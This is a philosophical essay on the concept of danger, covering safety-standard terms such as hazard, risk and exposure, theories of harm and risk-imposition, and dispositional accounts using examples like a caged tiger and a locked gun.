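# Danger: what it is, whether it has a threshold, and what follows from it

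## What do people mean by danger, hazard, risk and harm?

Danger is the possibility that something will cause harm, or the thing that might cause it. In conversation, most people use "danger", "hazard", "risk", "threat" and "peril" interchangeably. People who assess chemicals, machines or floods for a living choose between these words more carefully, because whether a substance poses a "hazard" or a "risk" can affect how people respond to it.

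One definition of danger in the everyday sense is the likelihood that something will cause a change for the worse. This seems right for a rotten staircase or an icy road. Knowing the terms professionals use makes it easier to judge how well the definition works.

### A tiger in a cage

Suppose a tiger lives in a cage beside a footpath. Safety training often uses this example, and *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, an explainer from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), uses nearly the same one.

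The tiger is a *hazard*, meaning a potential source of harm. It has the teeth and weight to maul someone, so it is a hazard even if nobody ever walks past.

*Exposure* is contact between a hazard and something it can harm. The bars of a tiger's cage keep exposure close to zero. If a keeper leaves the door unlatched, the hazard is the same, but a walker may now meet the tiger. Disaster planners use the word a little differently. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, applies it to people and buildings in hazard-prone areas, so a village on the slope of a volcano counts as exposed even during a century without eruptions.

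*Vulnerability*, in the same guide, means the characteristics that make a person, community or building more susceptible to a hazard. A toddler on the path is more vulnerable than an adult who knows to back away and shut the gate.

*Risk*, in the technical sense, combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, bases the probability on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the tiger, the probability depends on whether somebody is on the path, whether the door swings open, and perhaps whether a ranger with a dart gun is nearby. The severity is how bad the mauling would be.

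*Danger* can mean something close to what a safety engineer calls a hazard, or something close to risk. A tiger behind a shut door is dangerous in the first sense, but a walker outside is not in danger, in the second sense, until the door opens. Philosophers who think of danger as a disposition (a property, such as fragility, that shows only in certain conditions) tend to have the first sense in mind.

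BfR makes the same distinction when it assesses a food or a chemical. Its staff first identify the hazard, then describe the harm it could do, then estimate how much of it people are exposed to, and finally characterise the risk. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels are a hazard because chewing them releases hydrogen cyanide, which is toxic. But the quantities are small, and BfR expects no ill effects in people who follow the consumption instructions.

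David Towlson, a safety trainer writing for the trade publication SHP Online, thinks the tiger example is too easy, because everyone already knows what a tiger does to people. With asbestos, which manufacturers once sold as a wonder material, people had to discover the harm before they could recognise the hazard. He also points out that the usual definition covers everything, since anything could cause harm somehow. Nitrogen makes up about 80 per cent of the air and is harmless there, but in very high concentrations it displaces oxygen and suffocates people. Towlson says the hazard is the high concentration, and that in practice people call something a hazard only when they have a particular harm in mind and think it significant in the context. This seems right, and it means that even "hazard", which sounds more like the name of an object than the other terms do, involves some judgement about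 what matters.

### Five senses of "risk"

"Risk" is the word that technical writers have worked over most, and they have not settled on one meaning. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists five common technical senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). He had given the list before, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, used smoking to illustrate every item:

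1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is itself a health risk, the largest in industrialised countries.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
4. The statistical expectation value of such an event, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of how bad it is. The total risk from smoking, in this sense, is higher than from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
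5. The fact that someone is deciding with known probabilities. Researchers know the odds of the various smoking diseases so well that choosing whether to smoke is a "decision under risk", as opposed to a "decision under uncertainty".

"Danger" fits the first three senses but not the last two. Lung cancer is one of the dangers of smoking, cigarettes are a danger to health, and a forecaster can speak of a slight danger of frost, but nobody says that the danger of a power station is 0.3 deaths. Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions of risk have had virtually no effect on how people use even the word "risk" outside technical work, so there is little reason to think ordinary speakers have an expectation value in mind when they call something dangerous.

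Still, the fourth sense is the standard one in professional risk analysis. It came into the field through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power plants, and some analysts regard it as the only correct use of the word. It also makes the difference between probability and danger most visible.

Take two possible accidents, and measure severity in deaths:

| | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
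|---|---|---|---|
| Accident A | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1/10 × 10 = 1 |
| Accident B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 |

In the fourth sense the two risks are equal. In the third sense, where risk is plain probability, A is 100,000 times greater. Taking risk A ten separate times would give about a 65% chance of at least one disaster. Taking risk B ten times would almost certainly cause no deaths, but if a disaster did occur, it would wipe out a large city.

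Plenty of people would say B is more dangerous than A, or would refuse to answer until they knew more. But if danger is simply the likelihood of a change for the worse, A is 100,000 times more dangerous. The short definition therefore has to account for the size of the loss, and multiplying that size by the likelihood is only one way to do it.

Multiplying probability by severity also has problems. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so a rule that minimises expected deaths favours the second option. A cautious person might prefer the first because it rules out the large disaster, but under the rule that preference is a mistake. In another case, someone must choose between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability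 of 0.01. The totals are 0.9 and 1.0 expected deaths, so the rule favours putting the risk on one person, which many people find unfair. These cases suggest that two situations with the same expected loss can differ in ways that people care about, and that the word "danger" may refer partly to some of those differences. They don't prove that expected deaths are a bad measure for comparing, say, two valve designs.

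### How safety standards use the words

Safety standards need terms that different people will apply in the same way, and they make little use of "danger". The ISO/IEC guide defines sixteen terms, including harm, hazard, hazardous event, hazardous situation, risk and safety, but not danger.

Defining hazard and risk without the word "danger" avoids circularity. Merriam-Webster's first definition of "hazard" is "a source of danger", according to *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) by the forensic engineering firm Warren Forensics. The US Geological Survey's *What is the difference between hazard and risk?* also defines a hazard partly as a "dangerous" process or condition. Neither definition helps a reader who doesn't already know what danger is. ISO and IEC instead define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability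 of harm and its severity.

These definitions depend on the meaning of harm, which varies between standards. In the general guide, harm includes injury to people, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. In ISO 12100, the machinery standard that Warren Forensics discuss, it includes only physical injury or damage to health. If a press breaks apart in an empty factory, the damage counts as harm under the general guide but not under ISO 12100. Translation can add to the confusion. According to a note in Electropedia's *risk* (2013), part of the IEC's online vocabulary, the French word *risque* also covers the potential source of harm, which English speakers call a hazard.

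People often take "dangerous" to be the opposite of "safe". The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. On this view, a safe product still carries some risk. The guide advises against using "safety" as a label, on the grounds that it misleads people, and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". If "dangerous" means "not safe" in this sense, then whether something is dangerous depends partly on the thing itself and partly on how much risk a society tolerates.

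Writing on artificial intelligence has borrowed this vocabulary but does not always keep the distinctions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) observes that AI authors often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" is a security term for events that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In her example, the hazard is a language model that produces biased text, and the risk is a separate assessment of how severe the resulting harm would be and how often it would occur.

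"Danger" has one precise use in safety work, as a word on labels. The Z535 standards for safety signs, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves, grade hazards with "signal words". DANGER marks a hazardous situation that, if not avoided, *will* result in death or serious injury. WARNING marks one that *could*, and CAUTION marks one that could result in minor or moderate injury. Geoffrey Peckham, who chaired the committee responsible for the series, writes in *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels* (In Compliance Magazine) that manufacturers should keep DANGER for "the most extreme situations".

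The scheme mixes two scales, likelihood and severity. DANGER and WARNING cover the same injuries but differ in likelihood, while WARNING and CAUTION differ in severity. According to In Compliance Magazine, likelihood here means how probable the injury is if someone ignores the sign. A cabinet of live high-voltage equipment or the tiger's cage can therefore deserve the DANGER label even if it stays locked and never hurts anyone.

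The US federal workplace rule, *Specifications for accident prevention signs and tags* (eCFR), also distinguishes hazards by whether they are immediate. Employers must teach workers that a danger sign means *immediate* danger, and they may use danger tags only where an immediate hazard threatens death or serious injury. Caution tags are for lesser threats from potential or non-immediate hazards. Employers must follow this rule, but ANSI's *American National Standard for Environmental and Facility Safety Signs* (2011) states that ANSI standards do not themselves stop a company from making or selling products that don't conform.

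In both systems, DANGER is the top band of a scale, and a situation can be hazardous without reaching it. The everyday English word has no such minimum, since a forecaster can speak of a slight danger of frost.

### What the short definition leaves open

Defining danger as "the likelihood that something will bring about a change for the worse" is closest to Hansson's third sense of risk, but adds a cause. The definition leaves three questions open.

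People disagree about what counts as a negative change. The two ISO definitions differ on whether a wrecked machine counts as harm, and theories of harm differ on the more basic question of whether "worse" means worse than before or worse than things would otherwise have been.

Definitions also differ in the kind of likelihood they refer to. Hansson's example is a person who meets a grass snake and doesn't know whether it is poisonous. Grass snakes aren't, so there is no risk that it will poison her. She is in some danger if danger depends on what she has reason to believe, but in none if it depends on the snake. The ANSI labels are instead based on what would happen if she ignored a warning.

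The definition also leaves open how likely harm must be for something to count as dangerous. Almost everything has some chance of making something worse, which is the same complaint Towlson makes about "hazard". Either everything is dangerous to some degree, and the interesting question is how dangerous, or there is a level below which the word does not apply. Legal thresholds and warning labels use cutoffs that people chose, so they don't settle whether danger itself changes at any point on the scale.

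The moral side of that last question needs two more terms. A *moral agent* is a being whose acts can be morally right or wrong, and most accounts add that others can hold it responsible for them. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, because its interests count for their own sake. Most people would say the tiger is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because a keeper who starves it wrongs it, while the tiger does nothing wrong when it mauls a walker. A landslide is neither, though it may kill far more people than any tiger. In these cases, how dangerous a thing is seems not to affect which category it belongs to. It is less obvious whether that remains true at every level of danger, or how much danger is enough to justify regulating a thing.

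## What counts as a negative change, and for whom?

A tiger that mauls a walker leaves him worse off than he was that morning, worse off than he would have been at home, and in a bad way by anyone's standards. These are three different tests of whether he has suffered harm, and philosophers disagree about which one matters:

- On the *temporal* (or historical) account, people suffer harm when they end up worse off than they were before.
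- On the *counterfactual* account, they suffer harm when they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- On the *non-comparative* account, they suffer harm when they end up in a bad state, such as pain, illness or disability, however they were doing before.

*A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists Ben Bradley among the defenders of the counterfactual account, and Matthew Hanser and Seana Shiffrin among those who think that harming people means causing them to be in a bad state. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry defends the temporal account in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), mostly against Joel Feinberg, who used a counterfactual test. More recently, *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) argues for a version of the temporal account with a historical baseline.

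The tests give the same result for most accidents, but the definition of danger as the likelihood of a change for the worse has problems when their results differ.

### Three cases where the accounts disagree

Suppose a woman has a broken leg that is healing by itself, and a drug she takes for something else stops the bone from healing. Her health was 4 out of 10 before she took the drug and is still 4 a month later, but it would have been 8 without the drug. On the temporal account she has suffered no harm, because her health did not get worse. On the counterfactual account she has suffered harm, because she is 4 points worse off than she would have been. On the non-comparative account she has suffered harm because she still can't walk.

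A drug that stops bones from healing is obviously dangerous, even if all it does is prevent a patient's broken bone from getting better. The temporal account doesn't cover this case, because it takes "a change for the worse" literally, to mean becoming worse off than before.

Perry is far from certain what to say about cases where something blocks a patient's recovery. He tentatively suggests that the body has a natural tendency to heal, that the patient has an interest in that tendency, and that interfering with it is a worsening after all. He calls this slippery ground, because almost anything that stops someone from being better off could count as interfering with some "potential". He therefore limits the idea to potentials that belong to the being's nature.

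That limit leaves out a patient when a hacker cancels her cataract operation, since cataracts don't clear up by themselves. Perry could reply that she has lost an option she had before, as he says about Feinberg's case of a kidnapper who keeps a contestant from a pageant she would have won. But the more of these losses he counts, the more "worse than before" depends on what would have happened next. Hanser's view handles both patients more directly. He thinks suffering harm means either losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one.

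The counterfactual account has its own problem case, which Perry takes from a 1927 Wisconsin decision, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*. Two fires joined and burned down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone. The house would still have burned if only one of the fires had been lit, so on the counterfactual account neither of the people who lit them harmed the owner.

Feinberg held that when there is a backup cause, the first cause harms the victim during the interval before the backup would have struck. Perry removes the interval by imagining two fires that would have reached a house at exactly the same moment, except that the first burns up the fuel in the second's path. He thinks it indisputable that the first fire still harmed the owner.

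The result is even odder for danger. If a fire's danger to a house were the likelihood that the fire leaves the owner worse off than they would be without it, then lighting a second fire next to the first would make both safe. A defender of the account can correctly reply that the two fires are dangerous together, but a firefighter would also call each one dangerous.

The counterfactual account also makes it hard to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. On this account, a rich uncle who might leave his nephew out of his will would be a danger to the nephew. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists this problem and the problem of backup causes among five serious objections in the literature.

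The last case is a child born with a bad condition. Suppose something happens to a woman's body before she conceives that causes her child to develop only one arm. The child never lost an arm, so there is no earlier, better state to compare with. Perry again appeals to a natural potential, here a fetus's tendency to develop two arms. On the counterfactual account, this is clearly a harm, because the child would otherwise have had both arms. If the condition is instead an inherited disorder that the child could not have existed without, the counterfactual comparison fails too. Only the non-comparative account is left, and Perry points out that Shiffrin's wording can mean either that a bad condition is itself a harm or that it is a harm only if something brought it about.

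| | Worse than before? | Worse than otherwise? | In a bad state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug stops a leg from healing | No, unless the tendency to heal counts | Yes | Yes |
| One of two fires burns a house | Yes | No | Yes, if the owner is badly off without it |
| An injury before conception leaves a child with one arm | No, unless the tendency to grow two arms counts | Yes | Yes |

The last column looks best, but the non-comparative account has trouble with people who lose a great advantage. If a Nobel laureate suffers a brain injury that leaves her with average intelligence, she is in no worse a state than most of us, yet something terrible has happened to her. Shiffrin objects to the comparative accounts. If one person moves from −4 to −3 and another from +2 to +1, both accounts imply that only the second suffers harm, although the second is far better off. She doubts that harm in this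 sense deserves special moral concern. Perry replies with an example of two people who have schizophrenia, one severely and one mildly. If someone eases the first case and someone else aggravates the second until they are equally ill, it does seem right that only the second person has suffered harm.

Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* concludes that being worse off and being badly off are each enough for harm. Critics object that this account misclassifies temporary benefits and doesn't count death as a harm, and Unruh has since tried to answer them. Alastair Norcross rejects a single baseline. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, which argues against Norcross, reports his view that we can only say an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative would and better off than another would.

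Danger seems to require some kind of hybrid account. People call a drug dangerous because it might cripple someone, stop them from recovering or leave their child disabled, whether or not all three outcomes are judged against the same baseline. "Change for the worse" is therefore too narrow if it means only a decline over time. The definition should also include staying ill and starting life badly off.

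### Does danger need a victim?

The philosophers above mostly have in mind someone whose life can go better or worse. That someone need not be human. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, adopts a counterfactual account on which a tree that falls on his dog harms the dog. The cause need not be a person either, and Perry finds it quite natural to say that someone suffered harm during a hurricane.

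It is harder to say what counts as harm to a lake or a parliament. For Feinberg and Perry, harm is a setback to an interest, and interests are parts of someone's well-being. A lake doesn't seem to have well-being, but people say that fertiliser runoff endangers a lake and that a coup endangers a parliament, and the ISO/IEC guide counts damage to the environment as harm.

"Danger to the lake" can be read as shorthand for danger to the fish and to the people who swim there. This reading covers most such phrases, though probably not all. A painting in a burning warehouse is in danger even if its owner has forgotten it and nobody will ever look at it again. Danger seems to require something that can get worse by some standard, and a painting can, although nobody can wrong it.

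The same change can be bad for one thing and good for another. Runoff that kills a lake's trout feeds its algae. A coup that would destroy a secret police force is a danger to that force but may benefit everyone else. A full statement of a danger therefore has to name what is in danger and what would count as a negative change for it. People leave this out when it is obvious, as it usually is when a person is in danger.

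Future people raise a different problem. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that may leak in two hundred years. A leak would poison people who were healthy the day before, which is a harm on all three accounts. But over two centuries, the choice to bury the waste also affects who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people poisoned might never have existed if the government had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the choice left them worse off than they would have been. Philosophers, following Derek Parfit, call this the non-identity problem.

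This makes it hard to explain how the *policy* harms anyone in particular. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the waste is dangerous. A landmine is dangerous to whoever steps on it, even if the people who laid it don't know who that will be or whether that person has been born yet.

### When something both helps and hurts

Feinberg imagines a rescuer who can save a person's life only by breaking his arm. Feinberg thinks the rescuer hasn't harmed him, because the benefit outweighs the injury. Shiffrin and Perry think the rescuer has harmed him, but that saving his life justifies the harm. Perry argues that people have many different interests, such as health, dignity, privacy and property, and that there is no single underlying interest in which to add them up.

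Ordinary talk about danger fits Perry's view better. Open-heart surgery is dangerous even for a patient whose life it will probably save, and a surgeon who says so isn't advising against it. In another standard example, a careless taxi driver crashes and breaks his passenger's leg, which makes the passenger miss a flight that would have killed him. The passenger is better off because of the crash, but nobody would conclude that the driving was safe.

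Offsetting gains to some people against losses to others is harder to defend. A dam might protect ten thousand people from floods but could drown fifty villagers below it if it failed. The villagers are clearly in danger, yet if "negative change" meant a net loss across everybody, the dam would not be dangerous. Protecting the ten thousand is a reason to build the dam, and perhaps to move or pay the villagers, but it doesn't reduce the danger to anyone else.

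### Is being at risk already a harm?

In an example of Bowen's, a woman goes into her housemate's room at night and plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire, and the shooter never does it again. If the housemate hears about it in the morning, she may be terrified, buy a lock or move out. These harms are effects of the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether she was harmed even if she never finds out. They call a risk *pure* if it never materialises and its potential victim knows nothing about it. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) separates the claim that such a risk *constitutes* a loss of well-being from the weaker claim that risk and harm are only contingently connected.

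The answer matters in law. Adar and Ronen Perry explain in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023) that people can't sue for negligence unless they have suffered harm, however reckless the defendant was. They propose abolishing this requirement and letting people sue over unreasonable risk. If exposure to risk were already a harm, courts could reach much the same result while keeping the requirement.

Stephen Perry thinks that exposure to risk alone is not a harm. People have core interests, such as the interest in not being injured. Other interests derive from these, such as the interest in others neither trying to injure them nor exposing them to risk. Someone who acts against a derived interest may violate a right, just as a trespasser can violate a landowner's rights without doing any damage. But Perry has a strong intuition that this isn't harm, and he thinks anyone who disagrees needs to argue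 that derived interests are on a par with core ones.

Claire Finkelstein, as Rowe reports in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, holds that being at risk makes people worse off because it thwarts their preference not to be at risk. Critics ask which preferences count. If actual preferences count, a person who doesn't mind a risk isn't harmed by being exposed to it. If only the preferences of a fully informed person count, the risk disappears, because that person would know, for example, whether a gun was going to fire. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can avoid this problem by counting the preferences of someone who knows the odds but not the outcome, though he still concludes that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since defended the desire-based view while calling it widely unpopular.

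Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, makes a narrower claim about people who intentionally expose others to a risk, without their consent and with the aim of harming them. In one of her examples, a daughter shoots at her mother from a distance, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani argues that the mother is already worse off, because her daughter has treated her as a target and so set back her interest in dignity. She also accuses Perry of assuming his conclusion, because he asks the reader to suppose that the risk affects no core interest.

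Perry's supposition is fairer than this makes it sound. He grants that exposing someone to a risk can cause fear or indignity, which may be harms, but sets these aside to ask whether anything else about the exposure is harmful. So Placani and Perry could agree that the mother was harmed and still disagree about whether the risk itself harmed her.

Rowe has a good argument that the risk itself isn't the harm. In his example, Beth points a revolver at Adam, who doesn't notice. She thinks she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. Her action insults Adam as much as it would have with a live round, even though there was no chance he would be shot. If the insult is just as great without the risk, then the insult is the harm. Rowe adds that the one-in-six chance existed only in Beth's mind, and that her belief can't set back Adam's interests.

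Rowe argues that even a real chance of harm is not itself a harm. He imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls that fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes up. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that 13 won't come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. If the risk were itself a harm, Rowe argues, it would be worth paying to remove.

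Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that objective probability is the best judgement anyone could make given all the relevant facts. If a perfect predictor is possible and foresees that ball 13 won't come up, the probability is zero, so Adam was never at risk and the example proves nothing. If no such predictor is possible, Adam may face a real risk, which can set back his interest in safety much as a dangerously high temperature can make running unsafe.

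This answers the lottery example, but Perry could still say that Adam's interest in safety derives from his interest in not being shot. On balance, Perry and Rowe seem to have the better case, because the examples in which exposure most clearly harms somebody all include an insult, a fright or a lost opportunity that can explain the harm.

If a risk of harm is itself a harm, the definition of danger needs repair. Suppose the sleeping housemate's one-in-six chance of being shot is a harm. Then once the gun is pointing at her, she is certain to suffer harm, and she would be even if her chance of being shot were one in a million. So if danger is the likelihood of harm, every danger becomes a certainty. Weighting harms by severity doesn't help much. The harm of a one-in-a-million exposure is presumably tiny, but the obvious way to work out how tiny is to ask how dangerous the exposure was, which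 is what the definition was supposed to measure.

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd makes a similar charge of circularity. Placani answers it by distinguishing the harm done in exposing someone to a risk from the harm that the risk may lead to. The same distinction removes the circularity from the definition of danger, which becomes the likelihood of harms other than the harm of being in danger.

She also has to avoid double counting, since a broken arm seems no worse for having been a risk first. Her solution is that the final harm absorbs the earlier one. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that the earlier harm is an injury to dignity, because a man whose arm is broken by a mugger has been insulted as well as injured, unlike a man who breaks his arm falling off a ladder. It seems better to count the insult separately and leave it out when judging how dangerous the mugger was to the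 man's arm.

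## Is danger a property of a thing or a likelihood of an event?

A tiger is dangerous even while it sleeps, and even if it never hurts anyone. Fragility is similar, since a glass can be fragile for fifty years without breaking. Danger and fragility both look like dispositions, which belong to things. But the working definition makes danger a likelihood, and likelihoods belong to events, such as the tiger mauling somebody this afternoon.

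Philosophers usually describe a disposition by its trigger, which they call a "stimulus condition", and its manifestation. A fragile glass has a disposition to break (the manifestation) when something strikes it (the trigger). Everyday words tend to leave out part of this description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), someone who calls arsenic poisonous normally means that it is poisonous to humans, and the same word means a different disposition when the topic is dogs or birds. "Dangerous" leaves out even more, because it doesn't specify the trigger, the victim or the kind of harm. People can fill these in without thinking for the tiger, which has a disposition to injure people who come near it.

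### What would happen if someone came near?

The simplest account of dispositions is the *simple conditional analysis*, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed. According to this analysis, a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it if those conditions came about. A thing is therefore dangerous if and only if it would cause harm in certain conditions.

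There are well-known counterexamples to this. C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The wire would conduct electricity if something touched it, but it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, switching off a live wire just before contact. Philosophers call such devices *finks*. A *mask* leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing material does for a fragile glass. David Lewis's example of a *mimic* is a styrofoam dish within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any dish he hears someone strike. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile.

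The bars of a tiger's cage seem to mask its dangerousness. Whether the simple analysis counts a caged tiger as dangerous depends on how we describe the trigger. If the trigger is someone walking up to the cage, the analysis seems to imply that the tiger isn't dangerous, because it wouldn't maul him. If the trigger is someone coming within reach of its claws, the tiger still counts as dangerous, because it would injure anyone who did, even though the bars prevent that from happening.

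A locked gun is a clearer counterexample. If a child tried to fire a loaded gun with a trigger lock, nobody would get hurt, yet most parents would call the gun dangerous and want it out of the house. The lock is a mask, and a mechanism that pulled out the firing pin whenever a stranger gripped the handle would be a fink. A gentle old dog whose owner attacks anyone who pats it is a mimic, because patting the dog would get you hurt even though the dog isn't dangerous.

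Lewis responded to finks by adding a condition. He counts the wire as live if it has some intrinsic property (one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) that would cause it to conduct if it were touched and *kept* that property for long enough. This gives the right answer for the gun with the disappearing firing pin, which would fire if it kept its pin. It doesn't help with the locked gun, because that gun keeps all its parts and still doesn't fire.

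Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by specifying the disposition more precisely. They say that a glass in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Likewise, the locked gun is not disposed to shoot people when a child plays with it, but is disposed to do so when a child plays with it unlocked. Both statements seem true, and which one matters depends on whether the parent trusts the lock.

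Others qualify the definition and say that a dangerous thing would cause harm under normal conditions. Critics worry that nobody can spell out "normal" without making the claim empty. If it means only that nothing stops the harm, then even a pillow counts as dangerous.

Choi also thinks it matters whether the protection is part of the thing. He argues that an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass isn't fragile if it has a built-in feature that would change that structure as soon as anything struck it. Several philosophers disagree. If Choi is right, a gun with a built-in mechanism that disables it in a stranger's hands is less dangerous than an ordinary gun, while locking an ordinary gun in a safe guards it without making it less dangerous. This matches how people talk about guns, although the difference seems small if the safe and the mechanism are equally reliable.

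### How dispositions come in degrees

Some things are more dangerous than others, but a conditional is either true or false. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore replace the single conditional with many. They consider all the scenarios in which the trigger occurs, each specified in every detail that could affect the outcome. For the glass, these might include a light tap with a spoon, a fall onto carpet, a fall onto stone, and a blow through packing material. A thing has the disposition if it would produce the effect in a suitable proportion of these scenarios, and it has more of the disposition if the proportion is larger. The context determines which proportion is suitable.

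This account handles masks and finks without extra clauses. The locked gun is dangerous because it would shoot someone in many of the cases where people handle it, though not when the lock is on. The gentle dog isn't dangerous, because it would hurt people in very few of the cases where they pat it, and most of those cases don't include its owner.

It is hard to say how the cases should be counted. There are infinitely many ways to drop either a glass or a steel bar, so "more cases" has no obvious meaning. Some cases should presumably also count for more than others because they are closer to what actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes finding a non-arbitrary standard as a tremendous task, especially one that ordinary speakers could access.

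Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* defines dispositions without any trigger. She points out that dictionaries define "fragile" in terms of what can easily break, with no conditional. On her view, a fragile vase is one that can break *easily*, and what counts as easily enough depends on the context. Champagne glasses, tumblers, bricks and steel bridges can all break, but each breaks less easily than the one before. This is a good answer to David Towlson's complaint that anything could cause harm somehow. A pillow could suffocate someone, but in most contexts it doesn't do so easily, so it isn't dangerous. It is dangerous in a newborn's cot, where it could easily suffocate the baby.

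Vetter's approach also suits dangers that nobody triggers. A volcano can erupt without anyone disturbing it, and an old gas main may leak for no particular reason.

On either account, we have to specify which effect we are grading. A nettle stings nearly everyone who brushes against it, while a rattlesnake may bite only a few of the people who come near it, so the nettle is more disposed to harm. The rattlesnake is more dangerous because it is more disposed to kill. The proportion of cases in which harm occurs, like the plain probability of harm, leaves out how bad the harm is.

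Still, thinking in proportions brings the two answers to this section's question closer together. If we treat the proportion as a probability, which is a simplification, the tiger's dangerousness is roughly the chance that it mauls someone *given* that they come within reach. The danger a particular walker is in also depends on the chance that he comes within reach:

P(mauling) = P(within reach) × P(mauling, given within reach)

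Suppose the tiger would maul half the people who came within reach. If the cage is locked, a walker's chance of getting that close might be 1 in 1,000,000, so his chance of being mauled is 1 in 2,000,000. If the keeper leaves the door open, those chances might rise to 1 in 10 and 1 in 20. The walker is now 100,000 times more likely to be mauled, but the tiger is as dangerous as it was before. The tiger's disposition to maul can therefore be one factor in the likelihood of a mauling.

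### Whose harm?

A disposition to collapse isn't obviously good or bad. In *Vers une ontologie dispositionnelle du risque*, Grenier and Barton (2021) propose an account of what turns a disposition into a risk. They wanted a definition that medical databases could share, so they had to decide what category of thing a risk is. They argue that it can't be the unwanted event itself, because then a patient's risk of cancer wouldn't exist until the patient had cancer. It also can't depend on anyone's knowledge, because people were at risk of cancer long before they knew what cancer was.

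They answer that a risk for a person is a disposition whose manifestation would be undesirable for that person. The disposition is objective, since it exists whether or not anyone knows about it, but undesirability is subjective because it depends on the person's desires. An event is undesirable if it would be unwelcome given everything the person wants, even if they have never thought about it.

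In the main example, Paul is in a room whose ceiling has a disposition to collapse. Since Paul doesn't want it to collapse on him, that disposition is a risk for him even if he hasn't noticed the cracks. If he leaves the room and stops caring about the ceiling, the disposition remains but is no longer a risk for him. It may still be a risk for Daniel, who does care. So no disposition is a risk by its nature, just as no dog is a pet by its nature.

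Some social scientists say that dangers exist in nature, and that risks are the dangers a community picks out according to its values. Grenier and Barton think "danger" is the wrong word for what exists independently of those values. If nobody would mind an abandoned hut's roof collapsing, they see no more reason to call its potential to collapse a danger than to call a drawer's potential to open one. This fits the idea that a danger is always a danger *to* something.

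But desires seem to be the wrong subjective part. A man who no longer cares whether he lives is still in danger under a cracked ceiling, and so is a forgotten painting, which has no desires. It would be better to say that a disposition is a danger to something if its manifestation would leave that thing worse off. What counts as worse off may depend partly on what a person wants, but it doesn't have to.

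The ceiling example also changes two things at once, because Paul both stops caring and walks out of the room. If he left but still cared, perhaps because he owns the house, the collapse would still be a risk to his finances but no longer a danger to his skull. So his position, rather than his desires, explains why the danger to his skull ends.

### Dangerous things and dangerous situations

Paul's exit suggests that danger belongs to whole situations, of which a thing is only one part. Lewis held the rival view that dispositions are always intrinsic, so two perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. This view is natural for fragility, since moving a glass from a shelf to a padded box doesn't make it less fragile.

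Some dispositions seem to depend on a thing's surroundings as well as on the thing itself. Sydney Shoemaker observed that his key is disposed to open his front door but would lose this disposition if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself would not change. Jennifer McKitrick gives vulnerability as another example. As Vetter explains it, a city's vulnerability to attack may depend on defences outside its borders and on where its enemies are. Since vulnerability is part of many dangers, danger should depend on surroundings too.

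Peanuts are harmless to most people but can kill someone with a severe allergy. If everyone with the allergy were cured, peanuts would stop being dangerous even though the peanuts themselves had not changed.

Someone who thinks danger is intrinsic can borrow a reply from the debate about the key. The key still has a disposition to open locks *of a certain type*, whichever lock is on the door. Similarly, peanuts would still have a disposition to cause a reaction in anyone with that kind of immune system, even if no such person existed. This is true, but if such a disposition is enough to make something dangerous, then nearly everything is dangerous, because there is probably some possible creature that a glass of water would poison.

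Some dangers also don't belong to any single thing. Two trains heading towards each other on the same track are a danger even if both are in perfect working order. Someone who thinks danger is a disposition could say that the pair of trains has a disposition to collide, and Grenier and Barton do allow physical situations as well as objects to have dispositions. But if situations can have dispositions, calling danger a disposition doesn't show that it is a property of a thing.

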